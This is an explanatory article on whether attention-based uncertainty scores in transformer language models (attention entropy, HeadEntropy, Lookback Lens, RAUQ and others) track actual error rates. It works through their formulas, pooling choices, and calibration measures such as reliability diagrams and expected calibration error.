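# Are Attention-Based Uncertainty Scores in Transformers Calibrated Against Actual Error Rates, and How Can This Be Tested?

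## Attention, uncertainty scores and errors

A transformer is a neural network that reads text as a sequence of small units and, in the version behind today's chatbots, writes its reply one unit at a time. The replies are usually fluent but sometimes wrong, and fluency is a poor guide to whether a reply is correct. Researchers have therefore looked for signs of error in the numbers a transformer computes as it processes text. An uncertainty score is a number meant to be higher when the model is more likely to be wrong. Some scores come from the output layer, which assigns a probability to every unit the model could write next. Others come from the attention layers, which determine how much each earlier unit contributes to the current one.

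Output probabilities are assigned to possible continuations, so a flat output distribution at least concerns what the answer will be. Attention weights are assigned to positions in the existing text, and a flat attention pattern concerns where the model draws its information from. Before interpreting that pattern as a probability of error, researchers need to collect right and wrong answers and measure how attention relates to correctness.

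### Tokens, attention heads and the output layer

A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation, with a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens for English and German together. The network converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers (512 in the original base model), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In a typical chatbot model, every layer has an attention step, which moves information from one position in the text to another, and then a feed-forward step, which transforms the vector at each position separately.

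Several attention heads carry out the attention step in parallel. For the current token, a head computes a vector called a query, and for every token it can see it computes a vector called a key. The dot product of the query with a key, divided by a constant that keeps the numbers from growing too large, gives that token a raw relevance score $s_j$. A function called the softmax then turns the raw scores into attention weights:

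$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

The exponential makes every weight positive, and dividing by the total makes the weights sum to one. Raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head uses these weights to average a third set of vectors, the values, and outputs the result. When the model generates text, a mask sets the raw score of every later position to minus infinity. This makes the weights of those positions zero, so each prediction depends only on what came before.

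After the last transformer layer, an output layer gives each token in the vocabulary a raw score, and another softmax converts these scores into probabilities for the next token. The system picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the process. For each token, the model therefore produces one output distribution and many attention distributions. Six layers with eight heads each, as in the original design, give 48 attention distributions, and larger models have far more.

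### Entropy

Attention weights and output probabilities are both lists of non-negative numbers that sum to one, so the same formula can describe how concentrated either list is. The Shannon entropy of a distribution $p$ is

$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Attention entropy is the entropy of a head's attention weights, and output entropy is the entropy of the next-token probabilities. Suppose a head can attend to four tokens. If it puts all its weight on one token, the attention entropy is zero. If it puts 0.97 on one token and 0.01 on each of the others, the entropy is about 0.17 (with natural logarithms). If it puts 0.25 on each, the entropy is $\log 4$, about 1.39, the highest value possible with four tokens.

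The maximum entropy rises with the number of visible tokens. A head that spreads its weight evenly over 400 tokens has an entropy of about 6, although its weight is no more evenly spread than that of the head with four. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides attention entropy by the logarithm of the number of visible tokens, which puts it on a scale from zero to one. The result is not a probability, so a normalised entropy of 0.8 does not mean an 80% chance of error.

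### Why attention entropy is a different quantity from output entropy

When a model completes the sentence "I tossed the coin and it came up", an attention head might put nearly all its weight on "coin" while the output layer splits its probability evenly between "heads" and "tails". A model can also be almost certain of the next word while drawing on dozens of earlier positions.

Li and colleagues measured the correlation between attention entropy and output entropy in Qwen3, a family of open language models, while studying how reinforcement learning improves mathematical reasoning. Over 97,995 generated tokens, the correlation was −0.19, so each entropy accounts for less than 4% of the variation in the other. If both measured the same underlying uncertainty, they should correlate strongly and positively. The study averaged attention entropy across the heads in each layer, and an individual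 head could behave differently. It also did not set out to compare either entropy with errors. Even with these limits, the result is enough to rule out treating the two entropies as equivalent.

*Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (van Dijk, 2026) suggests that attention may be related to error because a model without reliable knowledge has no particular token to focus on, so its attention becomes diffuse. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues, 2026) develops a similar explanation further. It proposes the hypothesis that training sharpens the attention patterns that carry well-learned associations. Under this hypothesis, a diffuse pattern is one that further training would still change, and an answer that relies on it is more likely to be wrong.

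In both accounts, wide attention is the warning sign. Yet van Dijk also expects some false answers to occur when attention is highly concentrated on misleading tokens, and notes that concentration reflects confidence, "not necessarily correctness". If both patterns occur, narrow attention can accompany either a well-founded answer or a confident mistake. Arguments about the mechanism cannot establish how often each happens.

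### What counts as an error

The smallest unit that can be wrong is a token. In *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads*, Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, what King Henry is holding in the *Portrait of Henry VIII*. The correct answer is gloves and a dagger. The model's reply suited the question except for one token, "falcon", and at that token one head's attention to the preceding token dropped sharply. They chose this example for illustration. The method they built on the pattern scores the whole reply, because that is what a user accepts or rejects.

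An answer can be wrong even when most of its parts are right. Ostmeier and colleagues give the example of a parent who asks whether a 500 mg aspirin tablet is suitable for a feverish patient weighing 24 kg. The model correctly calculates the dose from the body weight and advises half a tablet. But this advice is dangerous. A patient of that weight is a child, and doctors avoid giving aspirin to children with a fever because of its link to Reye's syndrome, a serious illness.

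A model can also be unsure of the next token but sure of the answer. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model asked for the capital of France, which might reply "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". Its first-token probabilities are then split across wordings that mean the same thing. The paper avoids this by sampling many replies and grouping them by meaning. The problem disappears only when one token is the entire answer, as in a multiple-choice question.

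Any score computed token by token therefore needs a rule for combining the tokens, and that rule can affect which errors the score detects. Vazhentsev and colleagues observe that errors in summaries tend to spread across the whole text, while errors in question answering often occur in a single factual token. Averaging over fifty tokens can hide the uncertainty of one wrong token, such as "falcon".

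The word "error" has a further meaning in the theory of prediction, where the standard is the best possible predictor. Take a biased coin that lands heads 70% of the time. Someone who always guesses heads is wrong on 30% of tosses, and nobody who knows only the bias can do better. Someone who always guesses tails is wrong on 70%. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, split the expected loss on each input accordingly:

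$$\text{risk} = \text{Bayes risk} + \text{regret}$$

The Bayes risk is the loss of the best possible predictor, here 0.3. The regret is any loss above that, which is 0.4 for the person guessing tails and zero for the person guessing heads. The person guessing heads still makes many wrong guesses, but knowing more about the coin's bias could not have prevented them.

Which of these quantities a score should track depends on its use. Paplhám and colleagues prove that a system that declines questions to avoid losses should decline those with the highest total risk, whereas a system meant to avoid regret should ignore the unavoidable part of that risk. When they tested fourteen uncertainty methods on images, some that ranked at the top by one criterion ranked at the bottom by another. Measuring regret requires the true distribution of labels for each input, which they approximated using images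 that many people had labelled. Ordinary question sets have only one reference answer per question, so studies of attention scores mostly count whole answers that are wrong.

### Uncertainty from ignorance and uncertainty from the question

The split between avoidable and unavoidable loss corresponds to an older distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from something the model has not learned but could. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the question or the world and remains however much the model learns. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a language model asked for the probability that a fair coin lands heads. No further training would improve on an answer of 50%. *DEUP* (2021) linked the two distinctions by arguing that excess risk, another name for regret, is a sound measure of epistemic uncertainty.

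The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than these definitions suggest. Somebody who knew the exact physical state of the coin could predict the toss better than chance, and *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) concludes that the same uncertainty can count as aleatoric in one analysis and epistemic in another. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) shows that published definitions contradict each other. For example, suppose a learner has narrowed the possibilities to a coin that always lands heads and a coin that always lands tails. Its epistemic uncertainty is as high as it can be under definitions based on disagreement between the remaining hypotheses, but close to zero under definitions based on how many hypotheses remain. Kirchhof and colleagues add that conversation makes the distinction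 less clear too, because an ambiguous question that no amount of training could settle becomes easy once the model asks the user what they meant.

For questions put to language models, *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) makes a more useful, practical distinction between gaps in the model's knowledge, questions with several valid answers, and questions too vague to answer. "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War" has two right answers, and a model that has learned both may split its probability between them and be right either way. A model with a knowledge gap should decline to answer or look the answer up, a model with several good answers should give one, and a model given a vague question should reply with a clarifying question.

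A single score mixes these cases together, and there is some direct evidence that this makes error prediction less accurate. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that adding information about whether a question was ambiguous improved the prediction of errors from uncertainty scores across all the models, datasets and scores tested. Attention scores may or may not be affected as much as those scores were, but nothing in the definition of attention entropy prevents the problem.

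### What people want the scores for

Much of the appeal of attention-based uncertainty scores is that they add little computing time. Attention weights and output probabilities are available after the model answers once, whereas some other methods have the model answer the same question repeatedly and compare the replies. When Vazhentsev and colleagues timed both approaches on Llama-3.1 8B, an answer took 1.16 seconds on average without any uncertainty score, 1.17 seconds with their attention-based score, and between 6 and 11 seconds with methods that sample repeated answers. Ostmeier and colleagues likewise reported that their score adds under 1% computational overhead. However, a company that offers its model only through a text interface does not normally expose the attention weights these scores require.

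An uncertainty score that takes little compute could let a system attach a warning to doubtful answers, decline to answer, or send difficult cases to a person. A clinic whose staff can check fifty of the day's thousand answers only needs the score to rank answers by how likely they are to be wrong. If the clinic wants to send out unchecked only those answers with less than a 2% chance of being wrong, it needs an actual error rate, which a good ranking doesn't provide. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, Ostmeier and colleagues found that the smallest Qwen3 model they tested was wrong on 67% of questions and the largest on 31%. Even if a score separated right answers from wrong ones equally well in both models, an answer at the same position in the ranking would have a very different chance of being wrong in each.

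The question of whether attention-based scores are calibrated therefore has three parts. Does the score rank wrong answers above right ones? If so, can a function fitted on labelled examples convert it into an accurate probability of error? Do the ranking and the probabilities still hold on questions unlike those used for fitting? The large Qwen3 model that missed 31% of the trivia questions missed 43% on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, so a conversion fitted on trivia could easily underestimate the chance of error in medicine. Most of the published evidence on attention scores concerns ranking. Vazhentsev and colleagues, whose method is among the most widely tested, list better calibration in deployment as future work.

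## Uncertainty scores taken from attention and output layers

Llama-3.1 8B has 1,024 attention heads, so when it writes an answer of twenty tokens it computes twenty output distributions and 20,480 attention distributions. An uncertainty score reduces some or all of these to one number. Every score uses a formula to turn one distribution into a number and a pooling rule to combine the numbers from different tokens, heads and layers. Papers that use the same formula often use different pooling rules, so the name of a score doesn't always identify how a study computed it.

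### Scores from the output layer

Suppose the model answers a prompt $x$ with the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_N$, and let $p_i$ be the probability it gave to token $y_i$ just before writing it. The sequence probability is the product of these:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} p_i$$

It lies between 0 and 1, and a low value means the model was uncertain. Researchers usually take the negative logarithm, which runs from zero upwards and is high when the model is uncertain. Each extra token can only lower the product, so long answers tend to look uncertain. Perplexity corrects for this by averaging over the tokens:

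$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_i\right)$$

Perplexity is 1 when the model is certain of every token, and it has no upper limit. Perplexity and sequence probability can rank the uncertainty of two answers differently. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 has a sequence probability of 0.081 and a perplexity of 2.31. An answer of thirty tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a sequence probability of 0.042 and a perplexity of 1.11. The long answer is therefore more uncertain by sequence probability but less uncertain by perplexity.

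Neither score reflects how the model divided the remaining probability among the tokens it did not write. Output entropy is calculated from the whole distribution. Its average over the answer ranges from zero to the logarithm of the vocabulary size, which is about 11.8 nats (the unit of entropy under natural logarithms) for a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. *LLM-Check* (Sriramanan, Bharti and colleagues, 2024) tested two refinements. One uses only the most probable tokens at each position, because the very improbable ones probably add noise. The other averages the entropy within short overlapping windows and keeps the highest average, so that low entropy in the rest of a long answer does not hide a short stretch of high entropy.

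### Scores of how widely a head spreads its attention

When a head processes a token, it produces one row of attention weights. Take a head that can see four tokens and gives them the weights (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1). The Shannon entropy of this row is

$$-0.7\log 0.7 - 3 \times 0.1\log 0.1 \approx 0.94 \text{ nats}$$

*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) uses attention entropy directly as an uncertainty score. It treats high entropy as a sign of hallucination (false or unsupported output), on the reasoning that diffuse attention means unclear evidence.

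Ostmeier and colleagues call their score HeadEntropy. For each row they compute one minus the sum of the squared weights:

$$1 - \sum_j a_j^2$$

The squares in the example add up to 0.52, so the score is 0.48. This is the chance that two tokens drawn at random, with the weights as probabilities, are different. The name comes from a relative of Shannon entropy, the Rényi entropy of order 2, which is $H_2 = -\log\sum_j a_j^2$, and the score equals $1 - e^{-H_2}$. The score also equals the sum of $a_j(1-a_j)$ over all tokens, where each term is the rate at which a weight changes when its own raw score changes. Ostmeier and colleagues chose the formula for this last property because they expect wrong answers to be more common when the attention weights still change easily. They therefore treat a higher HeadEntropy as a sign of a higher chance of error, and they fixed that direction before looking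 at any labels.

Van Dijk measures how far a row is from uniform attention. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two distributions. Against a uniform distribution over $T$ tokens it simplifies to the maximum possible entropy minus the actual entropy:

$$D = \sum_j a_j \log\frac{a_j}{1/T} = \log T - H$$

For the example row, the divergence is 1.39 − 0.94 = 0.45 nats. A high divergence means concentrated attention, so the scale runs in the opposite direction to the other two.

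| Attention row | Shannon entropy | One minus squared weights | Divergence from uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.39 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 1.39 | 0.75 | 0 |

The three formulas rank the extremes the same way but differ on the two rows in between. By Shannon entropy, (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) is more spread out than (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), but by HeadEntropy it is slightly less so. Squaring makes small weights almost vanish, so HeadEntropy depends mostly on the largest weights. If the head keeps 0.7 on one token but spreads the other 0.3 evenly over 300 tokens instead of three, Shannon entropy rises from 0.94 to 2.32, while HeadEntropy rises only from 0.48 to 0.51. Prompts often have hundreds of tokens, so this difference matters more in real use than the four-token rows suggest.

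Text length also affects the formulas differently. A head that puts all its weight on one token has a Shannon entropy of zero however many tokens it can see, but its divergence from uniform is 1.39 with four visible tokens and 5.99 with 400. When the weights are equal, the divergence stays at zero and the entropy grows with the number of visible tokens. Entropy and divergence therefore sum to a constant only when the number of visible tokens is fixed. Dividing the entropy by $\log T$, as Li and colleagues did, gives a scale from 0 to 1 at any length, and the example row scores 0.68. The highest possible HeadEntropy is $1 - 1/T$, which is 0.75 for four tokens and 0.9975 for 400, so it barely changes with length beyond a few dozen tokens.

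In van Dijk's method, neither high nor low divergence is a fixed sign of error. Divergence tended to be higher in wrong answers, especially among the most extreme values, although the link van Dijk draws between missing knowledge and diffuse attention implies it should be lower. The method avoids assuming a direction by using a logistic regression, a simple classifier that learns the size and sign of each head's weight from labelled answers. The classifier outputs an estimated probability that the answer is correct.

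### Scores of where the attention goes

If the head in the example put its attention weight of 0.7 on a different one of the four tokens, none of the three spread scores would change. Other scores depend on which tokens receive the weight.

The Attention Score that Sriramanan and colleagues proposed in *LLM-Check* uses only each token's weight on itself. Stacking a head's rows, one for each token in the text, gives a square matrix with these self-weights on its diagonal. The matrix has only zeros above the diagonal, because no token can attend to later ones. The determinant of such a matrix is the product of its diagonal entries, so its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. Sriramanan and colleagues divide this by the number of tokens $m$:

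$$\text{AS} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \log a_{jj}$$

They then combine the heads of a layer. Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025) write this combination as an average in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* The score is zero if every token attends only to itself and negative otherwise, with no lower limit. In the example row, the current token comes last, so it contributes $\log 0.1 = -2.30$. If the 0.7 were last instead, it would contribute $\log 0.7 = -0.36$.

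Sriramanan and colleagues treat a higher score, meaning more self-attention, as a sign of hallucination. They illustrate this with two versions of a text about the television programme *The Ballad of Big Al*, one of which wrongly calls it "The Song of Big Al". In a middle layer of Llama-2-7B, the score averages −5.42 over the tokens of the wrong title and −5.85 over those of the right one. These correspond to typical self-weights of about 0.44% and 0.29%, so both the weights and the difference between them are small.

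No theory determines that direction, and *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) reverses it. The paper uses the same diagonal formula but interprets strong self-attention as a sign of coherent reasoning and weak self-attention as a possible sign of hallucination. Yeats and colleagues keep the original direction. Anyone who applies the score to a new model needs some labelled answers to find out which interpretation is correct for that model.

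Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, designed a score for tasks such as summarisation, where the prompt contains the facts but the model may still depart from them. For each head they compare the average weight on a token of the context, $\bar{A}_{\text{context}}$, with the average weight on a token the model has already generated, $\bar{A}_{\text{new}}$:

$$\text{LR} = \frac{\bar{A}_{\text{context}}}{\bar{A}_{\text{context}} + \bar{A}_{\text{new}}}$$

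This lookback ratio lies between 0 and 1. The hypothesis is that hallucination is more likely when the ratio is low, because the model is drawing more on its own words than on the source. If the first three tokens of the example row are context and the fourth is generated, the average weights are 0.30 for context and 0.10 for generated text, and the ratio is 0.75. If all four weights were equal, the ratio would be 0.5.

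Because the formula compares averages and not totals, equal weights give 0.5 for any mix of context and generated text. But the averages also make the ratio depend on length. If a head always puts 90% of its weight on a document of 1,000 tokens and 10% on the answer so far, the ratio is 0.009 when the answer has one token and 0.15 when it has twenty. For the first token there is no generated text to attend to, and *LEMON* (2026) sets the average for generated text to zero, which makes the ratio exactly 1. A low ratio therefore means something different near the start of an answer than it does further on.

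Chuang and colleagues average the ratio over a stretch of the answer for each of the 1,024 heads of LLaMA-2-7B, then train a logistic regression on these averages to estimate the probability that the stretch is factual. Ostmeier and colleagues tested an untrained version that averages the ratio over heads and treats a high value as a sign of a correct answer.

### RAUQ, a score that combines attention with token probabilities

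Vazhentsev and colleagues call their method RAUQ (Recurrent Attention-based Uncertainty Quantification). It builds on the pattern they saw at the token "falcon", where one head's attention to the preceding token dropped. The method needs no labelled answers and has four steps.

It begins by choosing one head in each layer. For every head $h$ in layer $l$, it averages the weight $a_{i,i-1}^{l,h}$ from each answer token to the one before it, and keeps the head with the highest average:

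$$h_l = \arg\max_h \frac{a_{2,1}^{l,h} + a_{3,2}^{l,h} + \dots + a_{N,N-1}^{l,h}}{N-1}$$

The reasoning is that only a head that normally attends to the preceding token can show a marked drop.

The next step gives each token a confidence $c_l(y_i)$. For the first token this is simply its probability, $p_1$. Every later confidence mixes the token's own probability with the confidence of the token before it, scaled by the chosen head's attention weight:

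$$c_l(y_i) = \alpha\, p_i + (1-\alpha)\, a_{i,i-1}^{l,h_l}\, c_l(y_{i-1})$$

The weight $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, controls how much the token's own probability counts. Vazhentsev and colleagues carry confidence forward from earlier tokens because a model that has made a mistake can assign high probability to everything that follows from it.

RAUQ then averages the logarithms of the confidences and reverses the sign, which gives one uncertainty value per layer:

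$$u_l = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log c_l(y_i)$$

The final score is the highest $u_l$ among the middle layers, roughly the second third of the model (layers 10 to 22 in Llama-3.1 8B). A higher score means more uncertainty.

The attention term can change the uncertainty score even when the token probabilities stay the same. Suppose an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, and let $\alpha = 0.2$, the value Vazhentsev and colleagues use for base models (those without further training to follow instructions). If the chosen head gives the preceding token a weight of 0.6 both times, the confidences are 0.90, 0.59 and 0.46, and the layer's uncertainty is 0.47. If the weight falls to 0.1 at the last token, the final confidence drops to 0.23 and the uncertainty rises to 0.70. Perplexity would be the same in both cases because it depends only on the token probabilities.

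With $\alpha = 1$ the attention term disappears and each confidence is just the token's probability. Every layer then gives the same value,

$$u = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i$$

which is the logarithm of perplexity and ranks answers in exactly the same order. RAUQ is therefore a combined score, and a good result for RAUQ is not by itself evidence about attention. When Vazhentsev and colleagues removed the attention weight from the formula and kept the rest, the average prediction rejection ratio (PRR) on Llama-3.1 8B fell from 0.413 to 0.330. PRR measures how much answer quality improves when a system discards the answers with the highest uncertainty, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the best possible order. The attention term does contribute, then, but much of the score's performance remains without it. For a one-token answer, such as a single letter in a multiple-choice test,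 the formula contains no attention at all.

The confidences in RAUQ are not probabilities of being right. Suppose the model assigns probability 1 to every token and the chosen head always gives the preceding token a weight of 0.6. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the confidences are 1, 0.68 and 0.53 for the first three tokens, and later ones settle near 0.38. A long answer would therefore get a higher uncertainty score than a short one, even though every token in both had probability 1.

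For models trained to follow instructions, Vazhentsev and colleagues replace the token probability with $\log|\mathcal{V}| - H$, the maximum output entropy minus the actual output entropy, and set $\alpha$ to 0.9. This difference can reach 11.8 for a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, so the "confidence" can exceed 1 and the final score can be negative. The score is equivalent to perplexity at $\alpha = 1$ only in the version that uses probabilities.

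Scores also depend on the software implementation. *Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.rauq*, part of the open library of uncertainty methods LM-Polygraph, adds 1 to every score. This doesn't change the ranking of answers, but thresholds chosen for the published formula would no longer work. Its default $\alpha$ for the entropy version on base models is 0.8, whereas Vazhentsev and colleagues used 0.5 when they tested that combination.

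It is also unclear which row of attention weights belongs to which token. A model produces each new token from the position before it, as *LEMON* points out for the lookback ratio. The token at that position is the one preceding the new token, so its weight on "the preceding token" is its weight on itself. RAUQ therefore uses the same diagonal weights as *LLM-Check*'s Attention Score if software labels each row by the token it produces, but the weights next to the diagonal if software labels each row by the token at that position. Vazhentsev and colleagues describe the Attention Score as based on attention to the preceding token and as a measure of confidence, while Sriramanan and colleagues describe self-attention that is higher in hallucinated text. A replication that mixes up the two conventions could compute a different score, or use the right one with its sign reversed.

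### Pooling over tokens, heads and layers

The table shows how each attention score becomes a single number for an answer or a stretch of text.

| Score | Tokens | Heads | Layers | A high value suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon entropy, as in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* | last answer token only | average | first, middle and last, each scored separately | an error |
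| HeadEntropy, untrained | average over a section, such as the question or the answer | average | all | an error |
| Van Dijk's divergence | average over the answer | one learned weight per head | all | no fixed direction |
| *LLM-Check* Attention Score | average over prompt and answer | average | one chosen layer | an error |
| Lookback ratio, with classifier | average over a stretch of the answer | one learned weight per head | all | a supported statement, by hypothesis |
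| RAUQ | average logarithm over the answer | one chosen head per layer | highest of the middle layers | an error |

The best way to combine token scores depends on the task. Vazhentsev and colleagues compared four rules for RAUQ on twelve datasets with Llama-3.1 8B. Averaging the logarithms gave the highest mean PRR, 0.413, and summing them without dividing by length gave the lowest, 0.198. But on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where they limited answers to three tokens, the sum scored higher than the average, 0.658 to 0.549.

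Averages also did better than extremes in other studies. Van Dijk measured AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random wrong answer as more uncertain than a random correct one, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. On trivia questions, replacing the average over tokens with the maximum lowered AUROC from 0.858 to 0.795. Ostmeier and colleagues compared the average, maximum and minimum in a trained version of HeadEntropy. For Qwen3-8B, all three gave 0.92 on trivia, but on medical exam questions the average gave 0.95, the maximum 0.87 and the minimum 0.73.

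Including the prompt can also change the result. In van Dijk's tests, attention over the answer alone gave an AUROC of 0.87, while attention over the prompt and answer together gave 0.82. Attention over the prompt alone gave 0.77. Since the model had not yet written any of its answer at that point, this signal must come from the question, perhaps from how hard or unusual it is.

Averaging over heads can hide a signal that only a few of them carry. Suppose a layer has 32 heads, one of which usually gives the preceding token a weight of 0.60 while the other 31 give it 0.05. At a wrong token, the first head's weight drops by two thirds, to 0.20, but the layer average only falls from 0.067 to 0.055. If the weights in the other heads each rise by about 0.013, perhaps because the sentence has a different structure, the average does not change.

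Vazhentsev and colleagues found this pattern in Llama-3.1 8B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In the chosen head, attention to the preceding token differed clearly between correct and incorrect answers, but averaging over all heads largely hid the difference. When they left the prompt tokens out of the Attention Score from *LLM-Check*, its mean PRR rose from 0.069 to 0.101, and using only the chosen heads raised it further to 0.144.

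The signal is sometimes shared among many heads, however. When van Dijk removed the 50 heads that mattered most to the classifier, AUROC on trivia questions rose slightly, from 0.858 to 0.872, so many heads apparently carried overlapping information about how concentrated attention was. Only certain heads specialise in attending to the preceding token, whereas every head's attention has some degree of spread. This may explain why averaging across heads hurts scores based on preceding-token attention more than scores based on spread. Averaging can still hide changes in spread if some heads widen their attention on wrong answers and others narrow it, because the changes cancel.

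One way to avoid this cancellation is to keep the heads separate and learn a weight for each. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps* (2025) does this with the Attention Score, using each head's log-determinant as a separate input to a logistic regression. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the pooled and trained versions as two different methods. Only the trained version needs labelled answers.

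RAUQ selects attention heads without labels and often selects the same ones. In layer 13 of Llama-3.1 8B, it selected head 28 for every input in both a translation dataset and a set of conversational questions. In layer 14, it selected its most frequent head for only 27% of the conversational questions, so the scores of two answers can come from different heads. This variation seems to do little harm, since using one fixed head per layer, chosen with 100 labelled examples per task, gave almost the same mean PRR (0.394 against 0.395).

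RAUQ is not very sensitive to how it combines layers. Taking the maximum over the middle layers gave a mean PRR of 0.413, the median 0.412 and the average 0.404. The Attention Score depends much more on the choice of layer. Sriramanan and colleagues found that its performance varied widely from one layer to the next, and their main results use layer 21 for Llama-2-7B, layer 19 for Vicuna-7B and layer 23 for Llama-3-8B. Yeats and colleagues found that the best layer also depends on the subject. For wrong answers in Llama-3.1 8B, it was layer 30 or 31 on multiplication problems but mostly layer 16 on historical dates.

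Ostmeier and colleagues always used the layer 80% of the way through the model, and *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* picks the layer on a separate validation set. Yeats and colleagues instead report the highest AUROC across all layers. With 32 layers to choose from, the highest AUROC will look somewhat better than chance even for a score that carries no information, and picking that layer requires correctness labels, which an untrained score is not supposed to need.

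## What it means for an uncertainty score to be calibrated

A probability of error is calibrated when it matches how often errors happen. Take all the answers to which a system gives a 20% chance of being wrong. If the system is calibrated, about one in five of them is wrong, and the same agreement holds at 5%, 50% and every other value the system uses. In symbols, let $E$ be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and let $r$ be the probability of error that the system gives. Calibration means

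$$P(E = 1 \mid r = p) = p \quad \text{for every value } p \text{ that occurs}$$

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, state the same condition for confidence, which is one minus the probability of error. Of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. The condition applies to collections of answers because a single answer is either right or wrong, which can't show that a 20% probability of error was correct.

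### Why a raw attention score is neither calibrated nor miscalibrated

The attention row (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) from the previous section has a Shannon entropy of 0.94 nats. This number can't be compared directly with an error rate, because the same entropy is 1.36 bits, and changing the unit doesn't change how predictable the model's errors are. The Attention Score from *LLM-Check* and RAUQ can also be negative, unlike a probability.

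HeadEntropy and normalised entropy both lie between 0 and 1, but for this row they are 0.48 and 0.68. At most one of them could equal the error rate among answers with that attention pattern, and only by coincidence, because neither formula includes any data on errors.

What turns a score into a probability is a calibration map, a function $g$ that takes the raw score $u$ and returns a probability of error $r = g(u)$. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) uses the term for functions that adjust a classifier's outputs after training, and *Uncertainty Distillation* (2025) describes such a map as running from the real numbers to the interval from 0 to 1. The ideal map is the true error rate at each score:

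$$g^*(u) = P(E = 1 \mid U = u)$$

Any uncertainty score can be calibrated by mapping each of its values to the actual error rate among answers with that value. If the score is unrelated to errors, every value maps to the overall error rate. The result is calibrated, but it doesn't help anyone choose which answers to check.

Nobody knows the ideal map, so researchers estimate it from labelled answers. Testing whether an attention score is calibrated therefore means testing whether the score and a fitted map together give accurate probabilities on answers not used to fit the map. The classifiers of van Dijk and *Lookback Lens* already include such a map, so researchers can test their probabilities directly.

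### Reliability diagrams, ECE and the Brier score

Suppose a model gives ten answers with uncertainty scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.40, 0.50, 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90. The fourth, seventh, ninth and tenth answers are wrong, so the overall error rate is 40%. Suppose also that someone treats the scores as probabilities of error without first fitting a function to convert them.

A reliability diagram compares these probabilities with observed error rates. It sorts the answers by score, divides them into bins, and plots each bin's error rate against its average score. With two bins of five, the lower bin has an average score of 0.25 and an error rate of 0.20 (one in five). The upper bin has an average score of 0.70 and an error rate of 0.60 (three in five). If the scores were calibrated, both points would lie on the diagonal. Here they fall slightly below it, so the scores overstate the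 risk. Guo and colleagues point out that the diagram doesn't show how many answers each bin holds, so a large gap may involve very few of them.

The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. It averages the gaps, weighted by the share of answers in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \left| \text{err}(B_m) - \text{avg}(B_m) \right|$$

Here $B_m$ is a bin, $n$ is the number of answers, $\text{err}$ is the error rate in the bin and $\text{avg}$ is the average stated probability. The two gaps are 0.05 and 0.10, so ECE is 0.075. The maximum calibration error is the largest gap, 0.10.

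ECE depends on how the answers are binned. With five bins of two answers each, the same data give an ECE of 0.225. This is partly because overestimates and underestimates no longer cancel within a wide bin, and partly because an error rate from two answers is mostly noise. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins and many later papers use 10, so ECE values from different papers aren't always comparable.

Replacing each score $u$ with $0.9 + 0.1u$ moves the scores into the range 0.91 to 0.99 but keeps their order, so a reviewer with time to check three answers would pick the same three. The bin averages become 0.925 and 0.97, while the error rates are still 0.20 and 0.60, so ECE rises to 0.5475. If all ten answers instead get a score of 0.4, ECE is zero because 40% of them are wrong, but the reviewer can't use the scores to choose which answers to check. ECE alone is therefore weak evidence of whether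 a score is useful.

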